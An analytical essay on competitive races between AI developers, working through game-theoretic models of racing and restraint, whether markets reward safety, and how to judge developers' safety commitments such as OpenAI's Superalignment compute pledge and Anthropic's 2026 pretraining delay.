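In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *μ*, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

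Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the hostility between teams. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all have chosen the same *s*. One team considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning, rather than watching a rival win, is worth *s* × *e* to it, because the winner's AI works with probability *s* either way and only the owner changes. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case it has now added *ε* to the risk of disaster. It stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

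*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With *μ* = 1 and maximum hostility, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and run a 50% risk of disaster. Five teams run an 80% risk. If hostility falls by half, the risk with five teams drops to 60% and two teams take no risk at all. A high *μ* means that skill matters more than corner-cutting, so teams have less to gain from taking risks. When *μ* is close to zero, they take no precautions.

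Information has a less obvious effect. The figures below follow from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for two teams.

| What each team knows | Risk of disaster if *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | Risk of disaster if *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

In both columns, the risk is lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. When teams know everyone's capability, the leader takes just enough risk to stay ahead of the runner-up, which is a lot if the two are close. When each team knows only its own capability (private information), the weakest teams take the most risk, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. Adding teams can therefore reduce the danger, although it usually increases it. With private information, *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to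 1.3% with five, because five teams are less likely to all be weak.

*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that companies compete less when they learn they are far apart, but may cut corners to win when they learn they are close. It also finds that races are generally at least as dangerous, and often more so, when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind pushed them towards the unsafe choice. People playing a game are weak evidence of how company boards would behave, but the result suggests that a developer's conduct while it is comfortably ahead may be a poor predictor of what it would do after losing the lead.

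Armstrong and colleagues assume that safety work always slows a team down. This is false of some safety work, such as training on human feedback, which also improves the product. The variable *s* in their model also stands for precautions on a single project. The model therefore explains why a company might skip a month of testing better than why it might not look for new safety methods, which can also protect later projects and those of other companies.

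### The price of one more month

In Gan's model of racing, which uses the safety-learning formula described earlier, knowledge builds up over time. Several companies are progressing from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses the best human experts. Each chooses what share of its computing power to put into capability research, and a larger share gets it there sooner. A catastrophe at any one company ruins them all. Otherwise, they compete for a commercial prize, which a company is more likely to win if it arrives earlier.

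Gan asks when a company would accept one more month of delay. The answer depends on these quantities:

- *N* is the number of companies.
- *r* is the monthly discount rate, the fraction of its value that a payoff loses by coming a month later.
- *B* is what each company is worth if there is no catastrophe, and *Π* is the extra prize for the winner. The prize makes up a share *π* = *Π*/(*Π* + *NB*) of the industry's total value.
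- *κ* measures how much timing matters in the contest. Each month of head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by *e*<sup>*κ*</sup>, where *e* is now the mathematical constant 2.718.
- *V* is the value of a month, meaning the amount by which cumulative hazard falls if every company takes a month longer. Cumulative hazard is the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the whole period. If it comes to *H*, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − *e*<sup>−*H*</sup>.

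Now suppose that the companies are level and one of them considers a short delay on its own. For each month of delay:

1. Only its own research becomes safer, so the industry's cumulative hazard falls by *V*/*N*. The company's chance of surviving to collect its payoff rises in the same proportion.
2. Its payoff comes a month later, which costs it *r*.
3. It falls a month behind. Its chance of the prize was 1/*N* and drops by *κ*(*N* − 1)/*N*<sup>2</sup>. Multiplying this by *Π*, and dividing by the company's expected payoff of (*Π* + *NB*)/*N*, gives a proportional loss of *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*.
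4. It accepts the delay if the gain is at least as large as the two losses together, so that *V*/*N* ≥ *r* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*. Multiplying by *N* gives

*V* ≥ *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

Under a common rule, all the companies delay together. The hazard falls by the full *V*, each company loses *r*, and none falls behind, so the condition is only *V* ≥ *r*.

Gan's baseline has three companies, a discount rate of 0.25% a month, a *κ* of 0.075 and a prize worth half of the industry's value. With that *κ*, a company that arrives a year before two tied rivals wins the prize 55% of the time instead of a third. For a racing company, *Nr* is 3 × 0.25%, or 0.75%, and the contest adds 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or 7.5%. The company therefore refuses a month's delay unless it cuts cumulative hazard by about 8.3%, while companies under a common rule would accept the delay for a cut of 0.25%.

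The hazard externality accounts for 0.5 percentage points of the difference, because a company that delays protects all three but counts only the benefit to itself. Gan uses a narrow version of the externality that leaves out everybody except the developers, so the common rule is the one that would make the companies best off. On these numbers, even a cartel that cared nothing for the public would move far more slowly than companies do in a race. Counting the public's lives would be a further reason for delay.

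| Situation | Computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two companies racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three under a common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three with a prize that ignores speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
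| Three under an unlimited common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan works out a case in which each company is conscientious enough to count in full the damage that its own research threatens to do to the whole industry, but still wants the prize. Such a company accepts a month's delay for a 2.75% cut in hazard and puts 3.1% of its computing power into capability research. The probability of catastrophe is 33%, which is much lower than 75% but still several times the figure under a common rule. Even a company that cares about the harm it may do to others does not slow down as much as it would if its rivals slowed down too.

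If companies in this model learned nothing about safety during a delay, slowing down would only mean more months of exposure to dangerous systems. An extra month would have negative value at every speed, and even a common rule would not slow anyone down. Restraint would therefore be pointless here without research, which somewhat weakens the idea that a developer must choose between restraint and research.

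### Restraint and safety work in a race

If one of the three companies slows down alone, it gets only part of the benefit it would get if all three had to do the same.

| Research share of the company that slows | Rivals' research share | Probability of catastrophe | Probability if all three slowed equally | Part of the common rule's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
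| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

A company that achieved a cut from 75% to 57% would have done a great deal of good, but it would also have given up most of its chance of winning the prize.

Safety work has a similar problem in Gan's model, where companies race faster when racing becomes safer. If every company must raise its safety share of computing power from 5% to 25%, racing companies increase capability research from 50% to 75%, and the probability of catastrophe falls only to 53.6%. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, it would be 4.1%. If safety research instead became 25% more productive, the probability would fall to 63% at the old speed, but only to 66% once companies race faster. Across the productivity improvements Gan tries, faster racing cancels 26–34% of the gain in safety.

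So at least two thirds of the benefit of better research remains, which is some reassurance for anyone worried that safety methods only lead developers to take more risks. Gan may exaggerate the loss, since the companies in the 25% case leave no computing power for customers. They lose nothing by this in the model because it leaves out revenue from customers before the end of the period, which no real company could ignore.

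In this model, openness about capabilities would help more than openness about safety. If every company published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, so they would all slow to the pace of the common rule. Real companies, however, publish late, keep some work private and have foreign rivals who read what they publish. Gan treats the result as an ideal case, and it would be rash to read it as advice.

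All these figures come from one author's illustrative calibration, which starts from the AI Futures Project's judgement of a 75% risk. Gan assumed that racing companies put half their computing power into capability research, then chose the *κ* that would make them do so. The model is therefore not evidence that competition is that strong. With a full-speed risk of 25%, the racing company's threshold falls from 8.3% to 1.7%, which is still about seven times the common rule's threshold. If the full-speed risk is below about 12%, or the period is shorter than about 13 months, no value of *κ* produces the assumed speed.

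Gan's model fixes the amount of safety work and lets companies choose only their speed, so it shows that companies race too fast but not that they do too little safety research.

### When companies choose how much safety to pay for

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models the underinvestment in safety that Gan's model leaves out. Each company chooses how to divide limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes disaster less likely but delays AGI. If the same total resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI tends to come sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

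There is also a critical number of companies above which the expected value of achieving AGI is negative, though companies race anyway. With fewer companies, each can expect to gain from achieving AGI. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well join and hope to win. The same reasoning could explain why heads of AI companies ask for regulation while spending billions on the race. They may sincerely want a rule that binds everyone, including themselves.

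In this model, giving each company more money always speeds up the race but doesn't always make it more dangerous. When there are few enough competitors, companies spend enough of the extra money on safety to lower the risk. A developer's claim that it needs to be rich to be safe might therefore hold in a market of two or three companies but not in a market of ten.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also think that a company can slow its rivals by credibly committing to slow, careful development. In Gan's model, however, a company that slows down can't assume that its rivals will follow. When companies are roughly level, a small act of restraint slows rivals only if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each company is worth without it, where *N* is the number of companies. That means more than three times for three companies and more than eight times for four. Below that threshold,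 rivals speed up. Gan's baseline case is exactly at the threshold, so rivals there respond only to large cuts.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that the advantage of moving first can make companies release AI too early, especially when their technologies are similar. But a company may also wait too long because it hopes to learn from a rival's experiments.

### When restraint is stable

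If AI development were a prisoner's dilemma, each developer would do better by racing, whatever the others did. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that it is one, arguing that racing isn't in the racer's own interest because it increases several risks, may bring smaller rewards than people expect, and makes opponents more likely to race. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield wrote about cooperation between AI developers in 2019 without a formal model. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) supplies one and finds that whether racing is in a developer's interest depends on how dangerous the technology is.

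In a model of this competition, two companies choose at every moment how fast to advance their capabilities, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and each sees what the other does. A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. If either company goes above the threshold, both risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits; otherwise there is no danger. "Pacing" means advancing exactly as fast as the threshold. A company's profits grow at the rate *α* with its own capability and shrink at the smaller rate *β* with its rival's.

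Let *λ* be the rate of disaster that companies face if they race ahead of the threshold, which Fudenberg and Koh average in a particular way if it changes over time. There are then three possibilities:

- If *λ* is less than (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the companies race. Racing together raises both companies' profits by more than the danger costs them, so lasting restraint is not stable.
- If *λ* is greater than (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is stable and unconditional racing is not. The danger is so great that a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.
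- Between these values, both racing and pacing are stable, and what each company does depends on what it expects from the other.

For example, let *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, so that the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. At *λ* = 0.9, which is between them, both companies would prefer to pace. But in Fudenberg and Koh's example, a company with a small lead over a rival that always races gets a payoff of 0.3448 by racing too and only 0.3396 by slowing down until the rival catches up. It therefore races, and the rival races for the same reason. Hassabis and Amodei sound as though they are in this middle range, where the problem is trust. If the companies cared about the public's losses as well as their own profits, pacing would start to work at a lower level of danger.

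Better safety methods help here. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the boundaries fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so a constant danger of 0.9 now rules out unconditional racing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, better methods raise the speed at which a company can advance with no danger at all, so pacing requires less of a sacrifice. Gan finds instead that companies race faster when safety research improves, because in that model the research makes every speed less dangerous, which removes a reason to slow down. A method that merely lowers the chance of an accident may thus encourage racing, while one that lets a company show it is safe at a given level may encourage restraint.

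*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is much more pessimistic. In its model, the loss from a catastrophe appears in every competitor's payoff and cancels out when each decides when to deploy, so even the prospect of an enormous disaster deters nobody. This is most plausible if the danger is the same whichever company deploys first. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by contrast, the danger depends on the most advanced system, so a leader that pauses reduces it, at least until a rival catches up. Much of the disagreement about whether fear can restrain developers is about whether one company can make the world safer by holding back.

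Restraint also depends on how soon companies can see each other's progress. Developers use new models internally before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building a capability and revealing it. A company that secretly speeds up can then build a lasting lead before its rival reacts. Companies can sustain pacing despite any delay when the danger is very high, but only if the delay is short enough when the danger is moderate. Outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay.

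This is consistent with the result in *Racing to the precipice* that ignorance is safest. The teams there choose once and cannot respond to one another, so they can use information only to judge how much risk they need to take to win. Companies that can respond may also use it to check that a rival is keeping to a slower pace.

Even so, better monitoring can backfire. *Racing to Ruin* models companies that decide when to stop for good. If each learns immediately when the other stops, they stop before the danger grows too great. If they learn slowly enough, both may keep going until disaster is certain. But faster detection also tempts each company to stop only after confirming that the other has. When companies partly trust each other, an improvement in monitoring can therefore keep them from stopping early, and only a larger improvement makes an early stop possible again. With very little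 trust, they always race to disaster, however good the monitoring is.

### Will the market pay for safety?

On the optimistic view, a careful company earns more. A business that uses an AI agent to run its payroll wants one that won't delete the records. Insurers could charge less to cover a reliable model, and investors may avoid a company if a single accident could bring ruinous lawsuits or a ban. The best researchers can choose their employer, and many care about safety. If these rewards are large enough, safety work helps a company compete, and nobody has to force the company to do it.

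A head start may also be worth less than the models assume. Writers in Lawfare argue that AI competition has no finish line, that rivals quickly copy and reverse-engineer new knowledge, and that AI products have few of the network effects that would protect a first mover. Social networks keep users because they become more useful as more people join, but a chatbot's customers can easily switch to a better one. If so, the effect on safety could be large. In Gan's model, halving *κ*, so that a head start is worth half as much, cuts capability research from 50% of computing power to 8% and the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 49%.

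We can use Gan's inequality to estimate how much the market would have to reward caution. Suppose customers, insurers and investors raise a cautious company's expected payoff by a fraction *m* for each month of delay. Its threshold then falls by *Nm*. To bring the baseline threshold from about 8.3% down to the common rule's 0.25%, *m* would have to be about 2.7% a month, which compounds to more than a third over a year's delay. A company might earn that much if the delay prevented a scandal that would have driven its customers away, but it seems less likely that the market would pay that much for preventing something nobody ever noticed.

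*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) acknowledges that safe AI may be somewhat profitable if the market or the fear of regulation demands it, but expects fierce competition to distort the calculation. Buyers probably demand safety most when they suffer the harm themselves, can tell a safe model from an unsafe one, and see failures often enough to learn from them. A model deleting a buyer's payroll records meets all three conditions. A model helping someone make a virus meets none of them, since the victims are strangers, the buyer can't judge the safeguard, and the event may never have happened before. Demand for preventing flattery is weaker still, because buyers may like being flattered. Insurers also have trouble judging the risk of catastrophes because they have no record of past claims, and a company that would go bankrupt anyway in the worst cases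 has little reason to insure against them.

Staff can press a company about more dangers than customers can, because researchers can understand dangers that customers never see. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* cites a July 2026 statement in which 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI. The number of signatures suggests that a careless developer could lose people it needs. But the signatories appealed to a government, which suggests that many of them doubted their employers could slow down alone.

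### Who would pay for a new method

None of these models includes a company deciding whether to invent a safety method that its rivals could copy. Armstrong and colleagues study precautions, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues let each company buy safety for itself, Gan fixes the safety share, and Fudenberg and Koh let the safety threshold rise without anybody paying for it. But the hazard externality applies to research too. For example, a method that reduces the danger of a shared catastrophe might be worth $1 billion to each of three equal companies and cost $1.5 billion to research. Together, the companies would get $3 billion in benefits, and each would be glad if another paid for the research. But none would pay for it alone, because each counts only its own $1 billion and not the benefit to its rivals or to eight billion other people.

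A company could try to recover the cost of developing a safety method by keeping it secret and advertising its models as the safest. This works best when customers can recognise the improvement in safety. If everyone expects the company to publish the method, it loses that advantage and has less reason to do the research. A duty to share safety methods may therefore reduce the number developed unless companies also have a duty to produce them.

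Under competition, developers will probably do plenty of the safety research that customers notice, even if no one requires it. They have the least reason to study rare catastrophes, dangers that arise when several companies' systems interact, and tests that might show they should delay their next model. A company's assurance that it is doing enough in these areas deserves the least trust, unless outsiders can see the work.

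## How to check whether developers have met the duty

The best evidence that a developer had advanced safety methods would be a list of new methods, each with a measured effect on some danger. Developers publish parts of such a list, but nobody outside can tell how complete it is or how much more the company could have done. People who judge developers therefore rely on things that are easier to count, such as safety staff, computing power, published methods, promises kept and delays accepted, but a company can do well on most of these without discovering anything.

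### What people count, and how it misleads

An announcement that 100 more people will work on safety means little until we know how many people the company employs. It would be a big change for a research staff of 500 but a small one for a staff of 5,000. We would also need to know what the 100 will do. Patching servers and reviewing flagged conversations is useful safety work, but it applies known methods. Counting new arrivals also leaves out the people who left. In August 2026, The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* relayed an Axios report that OpenAI had lost its head of ethics and several senior alignment researchers. Replacing one such researcher with two engineers from a product team would raise the headcount but might slow the research.

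The share of computing power used for safety is harder to inflate with job titles than the share of staff, but developers can still inflate it by relabelling product work as safety research. A low share is also weak evidence of neglect, because some good research needs few chips. In the experiment with automated safety researchers, for example, each copy of the AI trained its test model on a single chip.

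Published methods come closest to what the duty requires. But counting papers gives a minor variation on an old technique the same weight as a breakthrough, and it leaves out unpublished work. A better sign is that outsiders have reproduced the result and rivals have started to use the method, since rivals have no reason to flatter the company that invented it. That evidence can take years to arrive, and the company may have built several more models by then.

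It is easy to check whether a company has kept a specific promise. But judging companies by whether they keep their promises favours those that promise little, and a company can revise a promise shortly before it would have to act on it.

Delaying a release is expensive, so a delay seems to show that a developer is sincere about safety. To measure the delay, we need to know the original release date, which usually only the company knows, and rule out ordinary causes such as a late delivery of chips. A delay also counts only as restraint unless somebody uses the extra weeks for safety research.

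Most of these figures also include work that the company would have paid for anyway to please its customers. Only work beyond that is good evidence that the company takes the duty seriously, and companies do not report the two separately.

### OpenAI's 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI far more capable than people. It promised the team, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date". Such a pledge becomes a smaller share of the company's total computing power as the company grows, and a much smaller one over four years.

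Suppose the company's computing power grows by a factor *g* each year and the team keeps a fixed block of chips. After *t* years, its share is

20% / *g*<sup>*t*</sup>.

| Growth of total computing power | Share at the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles each year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 1.25% |
| Triples each year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.74% | 0.25% |
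| Quadruples each year | 20% | 5% | 1.25% | 0.31% | 0.08% |

These growth rates are illustrations, not OpenAI's figures. The last row matches Gan's assumption of a doubling every six months for the industry. If computing power triples each year, the block falls below 5% of the total after about 15 months, and after four years it is 20%/81, or about 0.25%.

That final figure is slightly unfair to OpenAI, because the team would have had a larger share in the early years. Over the whole period, the block comes to about 1.1% of all the computing power available. A fifth of OpenAI's chips in 2023 was also probably far more than any university could have offered. But the company could have made a very different commitment by promising a fifth of whatever it had each year.

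OpenAI seems not to have kept even the smaller promise. In May 2024, sources told Fortune (2024) that the company had never fulfilled it and had declined the team's requests for computing power. They said that vice president of research Bob McGrew delivered the refusals and that others, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. Neither answered Fortune's questions. The team published a paper in December 2023 on getting a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the lack of computing power had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

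Fortune's sources were anonymous, and most research teams want more chips than they get, but Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, criticised the company under his own name when he resigned. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team that same month, so it could not easily defend itself by saying that more than three of the four years remained. OpenAI owed the people who had relied on the pledge notice, reasons and some kind of handover, but they seem to have learned about the shortfall from resignations and the press.

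The 20% figure appeared again in August 2026. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's new system for monitoring its models adds a computing overhead of about 20%, and OpenAI is covering the cost itself. This doesn't show that OpenAI has met its 2023 pledge. The overhead is a percentage of the work being monitored, so it can't be compared with a fifth of the chips the company owned in 2023. It is also mainly for monitoring models, whereas the pledge was for research.

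### Scores for commitments and policies

Researchers have tried to replace scattered claims like these with systematic scores. Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 AI companies signed up to eight voluntary commitments that the White House had drafted with industry leaders. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence that each company had satisfied them by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores, and settled the rest with their colleagues. OpenAI came first with 83%, Anthropic second with 80% and Apple last with 13%. The average was 53%.

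One of the 30 indicators is whether the company advances AI safety research. Twelve of the 16 companies received the point, including Apple, which earned only four points in total. Apple and Anthropic get the same mark on this indicator, so it can't show whether either has done enough. Wang and colleagues know this, but the underlying commitment is so vague that they gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company's other conduct contradicted it.

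OpenAI also received the point, although the period covered includes the months when, according to Fortune's sources, it was refusing computing power to its main team for long-term safety research. Wang and colleagues used only information that companies had deliberately disclosed, and excluded leaks and press reports. This treats all companies alike and lets them correct their scores by publishing more, but a broken promise doesn't count if only journalists have reported it.

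Some of the other results partly reflect the scoring rules. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies, but membership was itself the main way to earn one of the points for sharing information. The average for protecting model weights is 17% in the paper's abstract and 23% in its table, because Palantir has a score of zero in the text but full marks in the table. This discrepancy hardly affects the overall picture, but it is a reason not to make much of gaps of a few percentage points.

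Since the Seoul AI summit in 2024, twelve companies have published safety frameworks, which are policies for identifying and controlling catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored these documents against 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%. Much of the shortfall therefore can't be blamed on immature science, since at least one competitor has already made the stronger commitment.

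OpenAI's 83% and Anthropic's 34% measure different things. Wang and colleagues asked whether a company had done at least something towards what it had promised, while Stelling and colleagues compared promises with what a nuclear operator would have to write down. The frameworks are also only documents, so a company could score well while ignoring its own policy, or behave carefully despite having a vague one.

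In the framework study, companies typically describe open research directions instead of safeguards against losing control of a model. They often promise to "develop" protections later, without specifying them. The companies are in effect conceding that some of the necessary methods don't exist yet, but their frameworks give outsiders no way to tell whether they are looking for them hard enough. For major steps such as pausing development, most frameworks use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", which commit a company to so little that it can hardly break them.

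The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers more of what companies do. Stelling and colleagues describe it as having 33 indicators in six areas, with the frameworks as only one part. It can therefore cover conduct that a reading of policies would miss, though it covers each part in less detail.

A broader survey suggests that many developers do not mention the problems that safety research is supposed to solve. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined 539 public documents from 200 listed companies, comprising the world's 100 largest and a random 100 of the next 900. A language model classified passages that mentioned AI risks, and people checked the results. The top 100 included 13 developers of general-purpose AI. Eleven of them acknowledged that AI might discriminate, but only two acknowledged misalignment. None of the top 100 companies acknowledged the danger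 that developers will race at the expense of safety, which experts in the same team's Delphi study considered among the most severe.

The sample has only 13 developers, so each one accounts for almost eight percentage points of either figure. It also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, because neither was publicly traded when Saeri and colleagues drew it up in December 2025. And a company may work on a danger without mentioning it, or mention it and do nothing, so the survey is best seen as evidence about disclosure. Saeri and colleagues note that companies that choose what to report tend to report risks to their own finances and neglect risks to the public. If so, outsiders will learn least about the dangers that developers have the least commercial reason to study.

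### What Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The earlier version committed it to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's score of 34%, the highest among the companies scored, was therefore for the earlier version.

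There is a reasonable case for letting companies revise such policies. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) compares early safety commitments to the first version of a software product. He argues that because nobody yet knows how to manage these risks, and waiting for rigorous standards could take decades, companies should publish rough commitments, try them out and improve them. He suggests that critics focus less on how rigorous the commitments are and more on how often companies revise them and whether the revisions resolve open questions.

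This is a good defence of revision in general, but it fits the February change badly. An engineer drops a feature because testing has shown that it doesn't work, but Anthropic had not discovered that pausing with inadequate safeguards fails to protect people. The new condition concerns its position relative to competitors, which has nothing to do with whether its safeguards are adequate. Stelling and colleagues had already found other frameworks whose commitments became weaker between versions. They recommend logging each change and the reason for it, because otherwise outsiders struggle to tell whether a developer has learned something or just lowered its standards.

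A company that drops a promise may still behave well, and later in the year both Anthropic and OpenAI slowed some of their work. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release, while it made its research environments more secure and extended its monitoring. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reported that the company's largest planned training run remained on hold. OpenAI later wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it restarted the run on 28 August, ten days after the announcement.

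OpenAI's internal checks may also have caused delays that the public never heard about. Zico Kolter, who chairs the board's safety committee, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman that on two occasions "we sort of formally requested a delay of models". Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that has criticised OpenAI's restructuring, calls this limited evidence that the non-profit is trying to do its oversight job. Court testimony is better evidence than a press release, but it doesn't show how long any delays lasted or whether anyone used them for research.

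Anthropic's main step was to delay pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next generation of models "by at least six weeks, from November to January", because it had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security before training them. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on 30 November 2026 in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the central passage. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) adds that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

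Anthropic had also transferred dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train and run its models. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that these transfers are indefinite and that more than 100 further employees are now following, including several senior leaders. These people could otherwise have been making Claude more capable, so moving them is probably a bigger sacrifice than the delay. But we can't calculate what share of staff works on safety without knowing the size of the teams they left and joined.

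Only some of the staff's work will count as advancing safety methods. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* lists restricted computing clusters that make it harder to steal a model's weights, more than 18,000 security problems found and fixed, and a plan to replace outside software with Anthropic's own. These precautions are valuable but mostly apply known security practice. Mathur also reports work on better training data and training environments to improve alignment, and a new practice of assessing how far each major algorithmic advance can be monitored before Anthropic uses it. This work could well produce new methods. Nobody outside the company can yet say how the staff are divided between the two kinds of work.

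Under the third measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Safety work is exempt once the model is cleared for internal use. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that Amodei calls the wait experimental. He wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

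Because safety research is exempt from the wait, it gets first use of each new model. The automated safety researchers described earlier worked in runs of up to 48 hours, so two weeks would fit seven such runs in a row. How much this helps depends on where Anthropic draws the line between safety and capability work. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile but detailed blog post, points out that Anthropic draws that line alone and has not said that anyone will check that the 14 days are observed or log which projects used the model.

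| 2026 | Step | What set it off | What outsiders can check | Likely contribution to new safety methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause without adequate safeguards | Competition, on Semafor's account | The wording of both policies | None |
| August | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks and expands monitoring | The July break-in at Hugging Face | Little beyond the company's statements | Small, since most of the work was on security and monitoring |
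| November | Anthropic delays pretraining by at least six weeks | No incident, according to Anthropic | A statement to investors that a delay took place, but not the original schedule | Depends on how staff use the time |
| November | Anthropic moves over 100 more staff to safety projects | The same decision to raise standards | Nothing yet | Potentially the largest of these steps |
| November | Anthropic adopts a 14-day wait before new models assist capability research | Concern about AI that improves itself | Nothing yet | Some, if safety teams use the head start |

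### How much is six weeks?

Amodei considers six weeks "very substantial", because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That seems right as a sacrifice in a race, but six weeks is less than an eighth of a year, which is short for research even by his own standard. In his September essay, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he argued that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of serious failure.

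The delay is also small compared with Anthropic's recent speedup, so the company is still moving faster than it was in 2025. ABC News reports an estimate by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If all progress stopped for six weeks of the year, which is more than Anthropic has promised, the other 46 weeks at double speed would still bring as much progress as 92 weeks did before. Tech Trenches gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times the earlier speed, and even at 1.3 those 46 weeks would bring about 60 weeks' worth of progress.

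A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had really delayed anything, or had just finished pretraining one group of models and would have spent these weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a public claim if it were false. The best evidence for the delay is Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October, which according to the blog Tech Trenches already said that the company had delayed pretraining "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft. A company that misleads investors in a prospectus faces legal penalties, so even the blog's sceptical writer accepts that Anthropic postponed something. The prospectus doesn't show whether November was ever a realistic date.

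Commercial products were not affected in the same way. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic released new versions of two of its models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Anthropic has since paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, which could cost it revenue if the pause lasts.

### The share price

Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened on 30 November and closed 15.9% higher, at $106.45. This does not prove that investors reward caution, because the announcement may not have caused the rise. In the racing model discussed earlier, investors would have to add roughly 2.7% to a cautious company's expected payoff for each month of delay, or about 4% for six weeks, to make it as patient as companies under a common rule. If the announcement did cause the rise, investors offered far more than that.

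There are too many other possible causes. Tech Trenches reports that the index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close, so funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares whatever Amodei had written. Investors could also have read about a delay in the prospectus a month earlier. Nolan mentions weekend rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption, which some experts dismissed but some investors may have believed. The shares had also traded for less than two weeks, so nobody knew how much they normally moved in a day.

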